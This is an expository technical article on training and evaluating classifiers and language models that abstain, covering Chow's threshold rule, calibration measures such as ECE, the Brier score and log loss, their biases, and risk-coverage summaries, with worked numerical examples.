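# Training models to abstain through calibrated probabilities: early methods and their limits

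## Confidence, calibration and the decision to abstain

Selective prediction, or prediction with a reject option, is the study of machine learning models that can decline to answer. An ordinary classifier labels every input, however unclear, while a selective classifier can return no label and leave the case to a person or a further test. C. K. Chow worked out the idea in 1957 for machines that read characters, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep networks.

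The usual way to decide when to abstain is to estimate the probability that each answer is right and withhold answers whose probability is too low. The decision is therefore only as reliable as the estimate. Between about 2017 and 2022, researchers proposed many ways to train neural networks to produce reliable probabilities, and some ways to train abstention directly, without using a probability. They designed most of these methods for models that pick from a fixed list of answers. The vocabulary and the basic decision rule carried over to chat models, but the methods had to be adapted because chat models write free text and go through further rounds of training that the earlier models did not.

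### From logits to a confidence

The last layer of a neural classifier computes one real number for each class, called a logit. A higher logit means that the network favours that class more strongly, but logits can be negative or larger than one, so they are not probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

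p(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and K is the number of classes. For example, a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, might give a photograph logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox. The classifier predicts cat, with a confidence of 0.67. A classifier's confidence usually means its largest softmax probability, read as the probability that its prediction is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses the term this way.

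The softmax formula guarantees only that its outputs are positive and sum to one. This makes them look like probabilities, but it doesn't establish that they should be read that way. Doubling the three logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence in cat from 0.67 to 0.87 while leaving the prediction, the order of the classes and the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

Softmax also divides its total of one among only the listed classes, a fixed list called the candidate set. If the same classifier receives a photograph of a bicycle, it still computes three logits and three probabilities that sum to one, possibly with 0.9 on dog. A softmax probability is therefore always conditional on the right answer being in the candidate set.

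### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. In words: among all predictions with confidence p, the share of correct ones is p. The standard comparison is with a weather forecaster. If it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for each of her other percentages, she is calibrated.

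Calibration is defined over groups of predictions, so a single forecast of 30% followed by rain shows almost nothing about the forecaster. Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and a finite sample may contain only one prediction at exactly 0.8137. In practice, researchers therefore group predictions with similar confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average is called the expected calibration error. Calibration also depends on the population of inputs. A classifier can be calibrated on photographs taken in daylight but overconfident on photographs taken at night. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use is called a distribution shift.

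Good calibration does not guarantee that a classifier's confidence is useful for deciding when to abstain. Suppose a classifier is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated, but any cut-off either accepts every answer or rejects every answer, because the confidence scores do not rank right answers above wrong ones. A classifier that gave 0.99 to each right answer and 0.98 to each wrong one would be badly calibrated, but it would rank its answers perfectly, and a cut-off at 0.985 would remove every error.

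For this reason Geifman and El-Yaniv hold that a score for abstention only needs to rank predictions coherently, and that its absolute values do not matter. This is correct for someone who has labelled examples from the right population and can search for the cut-off that works. But someone who derives the cut-off from the loss a mistake would cause, and applies it directly to the model's score, needs that score to be an accurate probability that the prediction is correct.

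### The selective classifier

Geifman and El-Yaniv define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The first member, f, is an ordinary predictor. The second, g, is a selection function that returns 1 to accept the prediction and 0 to reject it. In nearly all practical systems g consists of a score κ(x), which measures confidence in the prediction for input x, and a threshold τ:

(f, g)(x) = f(x) if κ(x) ≥ τ, and "don't know" otherwise

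The definition has barely changed since. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) also pair a predictor with a score and a threshold, and credit this setup to Chow's 1957 paper and to work from 2010.

Writing the system as a pair shows that the score need not come from the softmax. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the largest softmax probability with a score from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the output varies. They tested both scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the same network answered 60% of the images, its error on those it answered was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the dropout score.

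Researchers judge an abstaining system by its coverage, which is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, which is the error rate on those inputs. Suppose a classifier gets 150 of 1,000 photographs wrong when it labels them all, an error rate of 15%. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, it labels 600 of them and gets 30 wrong. Its coverage is then 60% and its selective risk is 30/600, or 5%.

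Neither figure means much alone. A system can achieve a selective risk of zero by answering a single easy question out of a thousand. If it answers nothing, its selective risk is undefined, because the definition divides by the number of questions answered. Raising the threshold usually lowers both figures, and a plot of one against the other (a risk-coverage curve) shows the full range of trade-offs.

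### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) approached the question of where to set the threshold by treating character recognition as a problem of statistical inference. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the smallest expected loss. Later writers do not quite agree on which of his papers to credit. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the optimal rule to the 1957 paper, while Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, attribute the cost-based model to a 1970 paper. In that paper, Chow also worked out how the error and rejection rates depend on each other.

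The derivation takes three lines. Let a right answer earn 1 point, let a wrong answer cost k points, and let abstention earn 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score of answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better exactly when p(1 + k) − k is above zero, that is, when

p > k / (1 + k)

The expected score rises with p, so the system should return the most probable class if its probability exceeds k/(1 + k) and abstain otherwise. If mistakes carry no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the system should always guess. If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer, the threshold is 0.5. A penalty 9 times the reward raises it to 0.9.

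When k = 3, the threshold is 0.75 and the expected score of answering is 4p − 3. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.9 on a set of questions but gets 60% of them right. Because 0.9 is above the threshold, the model answers. If 0.9 were accurate, the expected score would be 4 × 0.9 − 3 = +0.6 points per question, but it is actually 4 × 0.6 − 3 = −0.6. Over 100 such questions, the model gains 60 points from right answers and loses 120 from wrong ones, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on all of them.

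Not every miscalibration is costly in this way. The rule only asks on which side of the threshold the probability lies, a point that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses to argue that a system can follow Chow's rule without estimating the probabilities themselves. With k = 3, four cases look like this:

| Reported confidence | True probability of being right | Decision at threshold 0.75 | Expected score | Best possible expected score |
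|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | answer | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | answer | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | answer | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | abstain | 0 | +0.2 |

The model in the third row is overconfident by 14 points but loses nothing, and the one in the last row is underconfident by 30 points but misses only a small gain. Miscalibration does real damage only in the second row, because there it moves the stated probability across the threshold. But users weigh errors differently, so their thresholds differ, and a model that serves all of them needs calibrated probabilities over the whole range.

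The same rule turns up in the literature in several scalings, which can make papers look further apart than they are. In the classical version an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a rejection costs some amount ε. The system then rejects whenever the chance of error exceeds ε, so it answers when p is above 1 − ε. The scoring with k = 3 corresponds to ε = 1/4. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, fix the threshold τ first, give 1 − τ for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one, and obtain an expected score of p − τ. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) Kalai and colleagues propose that tests of language models announce a threshold t in the prompt and charge t/(1 − t) for a mistake, which is Chow's rule solved for k. (Their list of examples gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. Their own formula gives 3.)

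Choosing k is often hard. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of weighing the cost of disengaging an autopilot against the cost of a driving error. An engineer can avoid the choice by fixing a tolerable selective risk and maximizing coverage, or by fixing coverage and minimizing selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's: predict the best label, compute the expected loss for that input, and reject when the loss is above a threshold. Inputs exactly on the threshold may need to be accepted or rejected at random. Only the way of finding the threshold differs, so a selective classifier made of a predictor and a score with a cut-off is optimal under all three ways of posing the problem.

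All of this assumes that the true probabilities are known, and they never are. In practice, engineers use the model's estimates and hope they are close. Terven and colleagues observe that their own scoring rule creates an incentive to answer only when p is high enough, but does not provide p.

A model's confidence estimate is likely to be worst for unfamiliar inputs. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, separate two grounds for rejection. Ambiguity rejection applies where the classes overlap, so that even a perfect model would often be wrong, and Chow's rule fits this case well. Novelty rejection applies to inputs far from anything in the training data. One of their examples is a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger than those it was trained on. A softmax does not necessarily assign low confidence to such patients,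 so novelty rejection usually relies on a separate estimate of how unusual the input is.

### Changing the network or correcting its output

There are two ways to correct a reported probability of 0.9 that should be 0.6. In-weight training changes the network's own parameters, for instance by using a different loss function or training further on specially chosen examples. Post-hoc calibration leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts its output. Platt scaling, one of the oldest post-hoc methods, uses only two constants, a and b. For a two-class classifier, it takes the logit z, computes az + b, and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The constants are fitted on labelled examples outside the training set, and, as Guo and colleagues stress, the network's parameters stay fixed.

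Such a correction can fully fix the mistake in the worked example. Once the engineer finds that answers given with 0.9 confidence are right 60% of the time, the correction maps 0.9 to 0.6. The system then abstains, which raises the expected score from −0.6 to 0.

But suppose these questions are a mixture. On half of them the model is right 95% of the time and on the other half 25% of the time, which averages to 60%. A system that could tell the halves apart would answer the first half at an expected +0.8 per question and decline the rest, averaging +0.4 over all the questions. Adjusting the output number cannot achieve this, because the model gives every question in both halves a score of 0.9, and the correction changes them all to 0.6. More generally, a correction that always maps higher scores to higher scores keeps the questions in their original order. Rabanser and Papernot showed that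 such corrections do little to close the gap between a real selective classifier and an ideal one that accepts its right answers first. Closing that gap requires a score that uses more information about the input.

Training a second model to judge answers can improve the decision to abstain without retraining the model that gives them. Terven and colleagues tested both this approach and reinforcement learning on the answering model, using Qwen3-14B, an open language model, and factual questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The judge was a separately trained copy that scored the answers of the unchanged original. Compared with a post-hoc correction of the original model's own confidence, it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among the answers given from 23.0% to 14.5%. Reinforcement learning on the answering model produced no consistent gain. The experiment does not settle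 which approach is better in general, because it used one model and only 504 questions for each reinforcement-learning run, and on a second dataset the judge still scored worse than a system that always abstains.

### The kinds of model

Five kinds of model recur in this literature. An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A BERT-type encoder, named after a model Google released in 2018, turns text into vectors of numbers, and a small added layer uses them to predict a class or the start and end of an answer within a passage. A text-to-text model, such as Google's T5, handles every task by generating text, even choosing between two labels. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A chat model is a base model that has gone through post-training (instruction tuning, preference training, reinforcement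 learning) so that it answers requests in conversation.

The softmax runs over the possible answers in the image classifier and the encoder, but over the vocabulary, one token at a time, in the other three. Defining a probability for a whole answer therefore takes extra work in those three. Researchers can avoid this work by asking multiple-choice questions and comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D. Much of the early evidence on language models comes from such tests.

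### Unanswerable questions and wrong answers

A system may have to abstain because the question can't be answered from the material it was given, or because the model would get the answer wrong. Suppose a passage states that Lena Ostrow designed a bridge and Carl Wend designed its approach roads. Nobody could work out from this passage what the bridge cost. A weak model may also answer "Lena Ostrow" when asked who designed the approach roads, even though the passage names Carl Wend. "I don't know" would be the better output in both cases.

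SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset that Stanford researchers released in 2018, can be used to train models to abstain when a text lacks the information needed to answer a question. The first version paired Wikipedia paragraphs with questions whose answers were stretches of the paragraph. For the second, crowd workers added questions that the paragraph appears to answer but does not, for which the correct output is "no answer". A model learns to score "no answer" as another candidate alongside the possible stretches of text.

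*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, uses separate notation for the two cases. Answerability is a function of the question alone, a(x), and confidence is a function of the question and the model's response, c(x, y). (The survey adds a further ground for abstention, conflict with human values, which covers refusals of harmful requests.) This distinction affects how training labels can be made. A person can read a paragraph once and label a question as unanswerable, and that label holds for every model. But people can't label in advance the questions that a model will get wrong, and a list made for one model won't be accurate for the next.

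Chow's rule would make it unnecessary to distinguish unanswerable questions from those the model is likely to get wrong if the system had access to the true probabilities. Any answer to an unanswerable question has zero probability of being right, so every threshold would reject it. But the system uses the model's estimates, and a softmax over stretches of a paragraph must assign them probabilities that sum to one, whether or not the paragraph contains the answer. Wen and colleagues accordingly judge that answerability is hard to capture through a model's confidence. Recognising unanswerable questions also does not ensure that a model will avoid errors on answerable ones. A model can recognise every question the paragraph does not answer and still name the wrong designer with a confidence of 0.95 when the paragraph does contain the answer.

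Terven and colleagues used only questions with known answers, so every "I don't know" in their tests reflects a limit of the model rather than a defect in the question. To train their judge, they had the model answer each of 2,000 questions four times and marked all 8,000 answers right or wrong against the reference. A different model would have given different answers, so they would have had to repeat the marking.

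## Measuring calibration

To measure a model's calibration, we need to know how confident it was in each answer and whether the answer was right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.95, and 48 of these are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.55, and 20 are right. Its accuracy is 68%.

### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. To draw one, a researcher divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, called bins, and sorts the answers into them by confidence. Each bin becomes a point, with the average confidence of its answers on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence.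 The 100 answers give two points, at (0.95, 0.80) and (0.55, 0.50), both below the diagonal.

The diagram does not show how many answers each bin contains, so a bin with 3 answers looks as important as one with 3,000. Guo and colleagues printed a histogram of the confidences above each of their diagrams, which supplies the missing counts. As their main measure they used the expected calibration error, which Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht had proposed in 2015 and which weights each bin by its size:

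ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the accuracy and the average confidence in the bin. For the 100 answers,

ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.55| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

The largest single gap, here 0.15, is the maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk applications.

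Suppose a second model gives the same 100 answers but assigns each a confidence of 0.68. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.68, so its ECE is 0. But a constant confidence can't separate answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. The first model is more useful despite its higher ECE, because a user can set a threshold of 0.9 and keep 60 answers, of which 80% are right.

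### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. For the first model the score is

(48 × 0.05² + 12 × 0.95² + 20 × 0.45² + 20 × 0.55²) / 100 = 0.2105

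and for the second it is

(68 × 0.32² + 32 × 0.68²) / 100 = 0.2176

So the first model comes out slightly ahead, despite its overconfidence.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. (The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse, which is the case here.) To see why, let p be the true probability that an answer is right and q the confidence the model reports. The expected score is

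p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest when q = p. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between q and the outcome lacks this property. Under that penalty, a model with a 60% chance of being right would expect to lose 0.6 − 0.2q, so it would do best by reporting q = 1. ECE isn't a proper scoring rule either. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always predicting its overall accuracy.

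Log loss is the other common strictly proper scoring rule. It is the average penalty over all answers, where an answer with confidence p gets a penalty of −ln(p) if it is right and −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. When researchers score a classifier's probabilities for all classes, they use −ln of the probability assigned to the true class. The penalty for a wrong answer is 3.0 at a confidence of 0.95, 6.9 at 0.999 and infinite at 1, whereas the Brier score for a single answer never exceeds 1.

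This difference changes the ranking in the small example. The first model has a log loss of 0.663 and the second 0.627, so the second is better by log loss, although the first was better by Brier score. Under Chow's rule, either ranking can be right, depending on the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty is 3 times the reward for a right answer, the threshold is 0.75. The first model answers its 60 confident questions and scores 48 − 36 = 12 points, while the second abstains throughout and scores 0. If the penalty is 9 times the reward, the threshold is 0.9. The first model still answers those 60 questions but scores 48 − 108 = −60 points, and the second still scores 0. Log loss puts more weight on such high thresholds than the Brier score does.

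### Splitting the Brier score

A proper score mixes calibration with other things, and it is possible to separate them. When all answers in a bin carry the same confidence, the Brier score equals

Σ (n_b / N)(conf(b) − acc(b))² − Σ (n_b / N)(acc(b) − acc)² + acc(1 − acc)

where acc is the accuracy over all the answers. The first term measures miscalibration, and forecasters call it reliability, although a low value is the good one. The second, resolution, measures how far the accuracy in each bin departs from the overall accuracy. It enters with a minus sign because a model that separates easy questions from hard ones deserves a better score. The last term is the uncertainty, the score of a forecaster who knows only the overall accuracy.

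For the first model the three terms are 0.0145, 0.0216 and 0.2176, and 0.0145 − 0.0216 + 0.2176 = 0.2105. The second model has no miscalibration and no resolution, so it scores exactly the uncertainty, 0.2176. The first model is better on the Brier score because its resolution outweighs its miscalibration. A post-hoc correction that changed 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.55 to 0.50 would remove the miscalibration and keep the resolution:

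| Confidences | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 68% | 0.11 | 0.2105 | 0.663 |
| 0.68 throughout | 68% | 0 | 0.2176 | 0.627 |
| 0.80 and 0.50 | 68% | 0 | 0.1960 | 0.578 |

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proved that every strictly proper score splits in this way for forecasts over any finite list of outcomes. Log loss therefore has calibration and resolution terms too. In the example they are 0.086 and 0.049, which is why the first model has a worse log loss than the second.

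The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare different models' calibration by their Brier scores. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95 scores 0.0475. That is far better than any score in the table, although the model has no resolution and is no better calibrated than the last two rows. Researchers who want to measure calibration alone therefore still use ECE.

### How the bins change the result

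ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) gave an example in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. A model makes 450 predictions with a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with a confidence of 0.58, all right. With ten equal bins, every prediction falls in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. The average confidence there is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. Splitting that bin at 0.55 would raise the ECE to 0.465.

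The errors cancel because one group is overconfident and the other underconfident. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can only hide calibration error and never add to it. They also checked how much it hides in practice. They applied Platt scaling to an image classifier and measured the result on 25,000 ImageNet photographs. With 15 bins, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02. Finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large. (They squared the gaps and took the root of the average, but found the same pattern with absolute gaps.)

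The placement of bin boundaries also affects the ECE. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, but neural classifiers tend to make most of their predictions with confidence close to 1. According to Nixon and colleagues, one or two of the usual 10 to 20 bins therefore determine most of the ECE.

The way calibration error is computed can change which method looks best. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight post-hoc calibration methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, under 32 versions of the error. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, came first under ordinary ECE, and a method that corrects each class separately came sixth. The class-by-class method came first when they computed the error separately for each class, but last when they also squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

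### Bias in small samples

With limited data, ECE also errs in the opposite direction, by overestimating calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.8. It will most often get eight right, but seven or nine are also common, and either result produces a gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy. Because ECE takes absolute values, a surplus in one bin cannot offset a shortfall in another. The expected gap in this bin is about 0.097, though the true calibration error is zero. With 1,000 answers in the bin, the expected gap falls to about 0.01.

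In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured this bias by simulation. They fitted curves to the confidences and accuracies of real image classifiers, generated artificial predictions from the curves, and compared the measured ECE with the true calibration error, which they could calculate. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem because most calibration research is meant to produce such models.

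The bias can affect which post-hoc method researchers choose. Roelofs and colleagues chose among three such methods for each of ten classifiers, once with ECE and once with their best estimate of the true error. The two choices matched for only three classifiers. In another simulation, detecting a miscalibration of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500 examples, a test could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10 points, so a benchmark of a few hundred questions is too small to reveal subtler errors.

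More bins reduce the cancelling but leave fewer answers in each, which increases the noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) later derived a number of bins that minimises their bound on the bias. No fixed number, including the customary 15, suits every dataset.

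### Top answers and averages

ECE usually measures calibration only for the class with the highest probability. Kumar and colleagues describe a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. ECE uses only the 50%, but the doctor may care most about the 10%. This omission does little harm if the system only has to return its best answer or abstain, because that decision depends on the top probability alone, but it matters when somebody acts on the whole list of probabilities.

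Averaging over different kinds of questions causes more trouble for abstention. Suppose half of the 100 questions concern biology and half concern law. The second model, which always gives a confidence of 0.68, gets 90% of the biology questions and 46% of the law questions right. Its ECE is still 0, but its confidence is 22 points too low in biology and 22 points too high in law. A lawyer who trusted its answers because of the 0.68 confidence would be wrong 54% of the time.

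In real models, an overall calibration score can hide errors that appear when classes or difficulty levels are measured separately. On ImageNet, Nixon and colleagues found that histogram binning, a post-hoc method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, cut the ordinary ECE from 0.067 to 0.015. When they computed the error separately for each class, it fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. For language models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. The average therefore depends on the test's mix of easy and hard questions.

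### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to choose the bin boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of answers. Nixon and colleagues' version, adaptive calibration error, also covers the probabilities of all classes. Its rankings of post-hoc methods changed less with the number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins gave a smaller bias than equal-width bins for each of the binned measures they tried. But where answers are sparse, a bin can become very wide, and opposite errors can cancel inside it. Roelofs and colleagues also proposed adding bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, which avoids having to choose the number of bins. This version matched the reference choice of post-hoc method for seven of the ten classifiers, while ordinary ECE matched it for three.

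Debiased estimators subtract the part of the gap that chance alone would produce. For squared gaps, Kumar and colleagues recommend a formula from meteorology that subtracts acc(b)(1 − acc(b)) / (n_b − 1) from the squared gap in each bin. For the first model in the 100-answer example, the corrections add up to 0.0042, which lowers the calibration term from 0.0145 to 0.0103, so more than a quarter of the measured miscalibration could be noise. The formula divides by zero when a bin has a single answer, and *h-calibration* (2025) avoids it with equal-width bins because some of them may hold too few samples. The ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps, which have no such simple formula, so Kumar and colleagues simulate new accuracies for each bin, estimate the bias from them and subtract it.

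Debiased errors still need careful interpretation. On three image datasets, *T-Cal* (2022) found no clear relation between them and the results of statistical tests for miscalibration.

Classwise measures also take the other classes into account. The static calibration error of Nixon and colleagues computes an ECE for the probabilities of each class and averages the results. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) reports that a widely used program pools the classes instead of treating them separately, so papers that report static calibration error may not all be measuring the same thing. Multicalibration is a stronger requirement for subgroups other than classes, under which a model must be calibrated within each of many groups at once. Dividing the data this way leaves fewer answers per group, so the small-sample bias returns.

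Smooth measures avoid bins. The smooth ECE that Błasiok and Nakkiran published in 2024 estimates the accuracy at each confidence from all nearby answers, giving closer ones more weight. It tracks a different quantity, the distance from calibration, which is how far the confidences would have to move to make the model calibrated. The choice of quantity can change whether a model counts as well calibrated. In the example with confidences of 0.52 and 0.58, moving every confidence to 0.55 would make the model perfectly calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.03. By this standard the model is nearly calibrated, and the ECE of 0.003 was less misleading than Nixon and colleagues thought. But a user who could tell 0.52 from 0.58 would know exactly which answers were right, and the confidences don't convey that. Either reading is defensible, depending on whether small differences in confidence mean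 anything to the user.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration error by how much a post-hoc correction would improve a model's score. In the 100-answer example, the best correction lowers the Brier score from 0.2105 to 0.1960, and the difference of 0.0145 is the calibration term. The method fits the correction on four fifths of the data, measures the improvement on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been the test set once. A poor correction improves the score less, so on average the estimate never exceeds the true error. With an adapted loss, the same procedure also estimates the absolute gap measured by ordinary ECE and can split it into overconfidence and underconfidence.

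To test the method, Berta and colleagues generated artificial labels for the predictions of real classifiers, so that they knew the true calibration error. For absolute gaps with two classes, most estimators that used the same data for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. But plain ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE on accuracy, which suggests that much of the gain with two classes comes from changing the bins. The classifiers used tabular data and many were already well calibrated, so the result may not apply to language models.

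### Current advice for language models

The original form of ECE is still common despite these repairs. *h-calibration* (2025) describes equal-width bins as the usual setup, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls ECE the most common calibration measure in deep learning. Some studies report several measures together. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which tested 14 language models as judges of other models' answers, reports ECE, an adaptive version of ECE, the maximum calibration error, the Brier score and log loss.

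Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think the larger problem is that developers rarely measure calibration. They found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the earlier GPT-4 report had included some. They want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score, and reviewers to treat its absence as a methodological flaw. They leave the choice of measure open but ask researchers to state where the confidence comes from, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while the percentages it writes in its answers are not, or the reverse. They also distinguish calibration scores from AUROC, which measures only ranking. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. In the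 100-answer example, it is 0.67 for the first model and 0.5, no better than chance, for the second.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose the Brier score for *ConfidenceBench*, which asks 15 leading language models to state their confidence, because a proper rule rewards honest reports. Several models scored worse than a baseline the benchmark calls "calibrated-random", despite reasonable accuracy, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The benchmark needs no access to a model's internal probabilities, so it also works for models that companies offer only as a service. Its scores do, however, inherit the uncertainty term, and a difference between two models may partly reflect how often they are right.

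All these measures require each output to be marked right or wrong, which is hard to do for a summary or a translation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes an alternative called rank-calibration error, which checks whether a model's more uncertain outputs receive lower quality scores.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration is too weak a test, even when measured well, because a model's confidences should also be consistent with each other, as probabilities are. A model that gives 0.7 to the claim that a bridge opened in 1932 should give at least 0.7 to the claim that it opened in the 1930s. In their tests, models gave the logically easier question the lower confidence 31% of the time, and common methods for reducing calibration error left such inconsistencies unchanged.

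## Measuring abstention and setting the threshold

Calibration scores don't show how many errors remain once a model starts to abstain. The model in the earlier example gives 60 of its 100 answers a confidence of 0.95 and the other 40 a confidence of 0.55. With a threshold of 0.9, it answers only the confident 60 and gets 12 wrong, so its selective risk is 20% at a coverage of 60%. With a threshold of 0.5, it answers everything and gets 32 wrong.

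The model that reports 0.68 for every question also gets 32 of the 100 wrong, but no threshold can lower its error rate. Even if it answered only 60 questions picked at random, its expected error rate would still be 32%.

### The risk-coverage curve and its summaries

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every coverage from 0 to 1. When several answers have the same confidence, the evaluator can assume the system accepts them in random order. The first model's curve then stays at 20% up to a coverage of 0.6 and rises to 32% at full coverage. The second model's curve is flat at 32%. A perfect ranking would put all 68 right answers first, so its curve would stay at zero up to a coverage of 0.68 and then rise to 32%.

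Curves can cross, and researchers who compare many methods usually want a single number. Four are in use:

- The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. Lower is better.
- The excess AURC (E-AURC), which Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed in 2018, subtracts the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have.
- AUROC, already defined, measures ranking alone. Higher is better.
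- The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) comes from Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Generalized risk is the number of wrong answers given, divided by all inputs and not only by the accepted ones. At a coverage of 60%, it is 12/100 for the first model. Lower is better.

| Confidences | AURC | E-AURC | AUROC | AUGRC |
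|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.228 | 0.170 | 0.67 | 0.124 |
| 0.68 throughout | 0.320 | 0.262 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.058 | 0 | 1 | 0.051 |

The measures agree here because all three rows have the same accuracy. They can disagree when accuracy differs.

### What each summary rewards wrongly

AUROC doesn't measure how often the model is right, so a model can improve its AUROC by making errors that are easy to spot. Suppose the first model answered 20 more questions with nonsense, each with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy would fall from 68% to 57%, but its AUROC would rise from 0.67 to 0.79.

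E-AURC depends on accuracy, even though it was meant to measure only ranking. A model with accuracy a and constant confidence has an AURC of 1 − a. A perfect ranking of its answers would have an AURC of 1 − a + a ln(a). E-AURC is the difference, −a ln(a), which is 0.262 for an accuracy of 68% and 0.049 for an accuracy of 95%. The second model scores about five times better, although neither model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

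AURC gives heavy weight to the most confident mistakes. If the most confident answer is wrong, the error counts towards the selective risk at every coverage, and at low coverage the selective risk divides it by very few answers. Among 100 answers ranked by confidence, a mistake in first place adds about seven times as much to the AURC as a mistake in 50th place. For AUGRC the ratio is about two.

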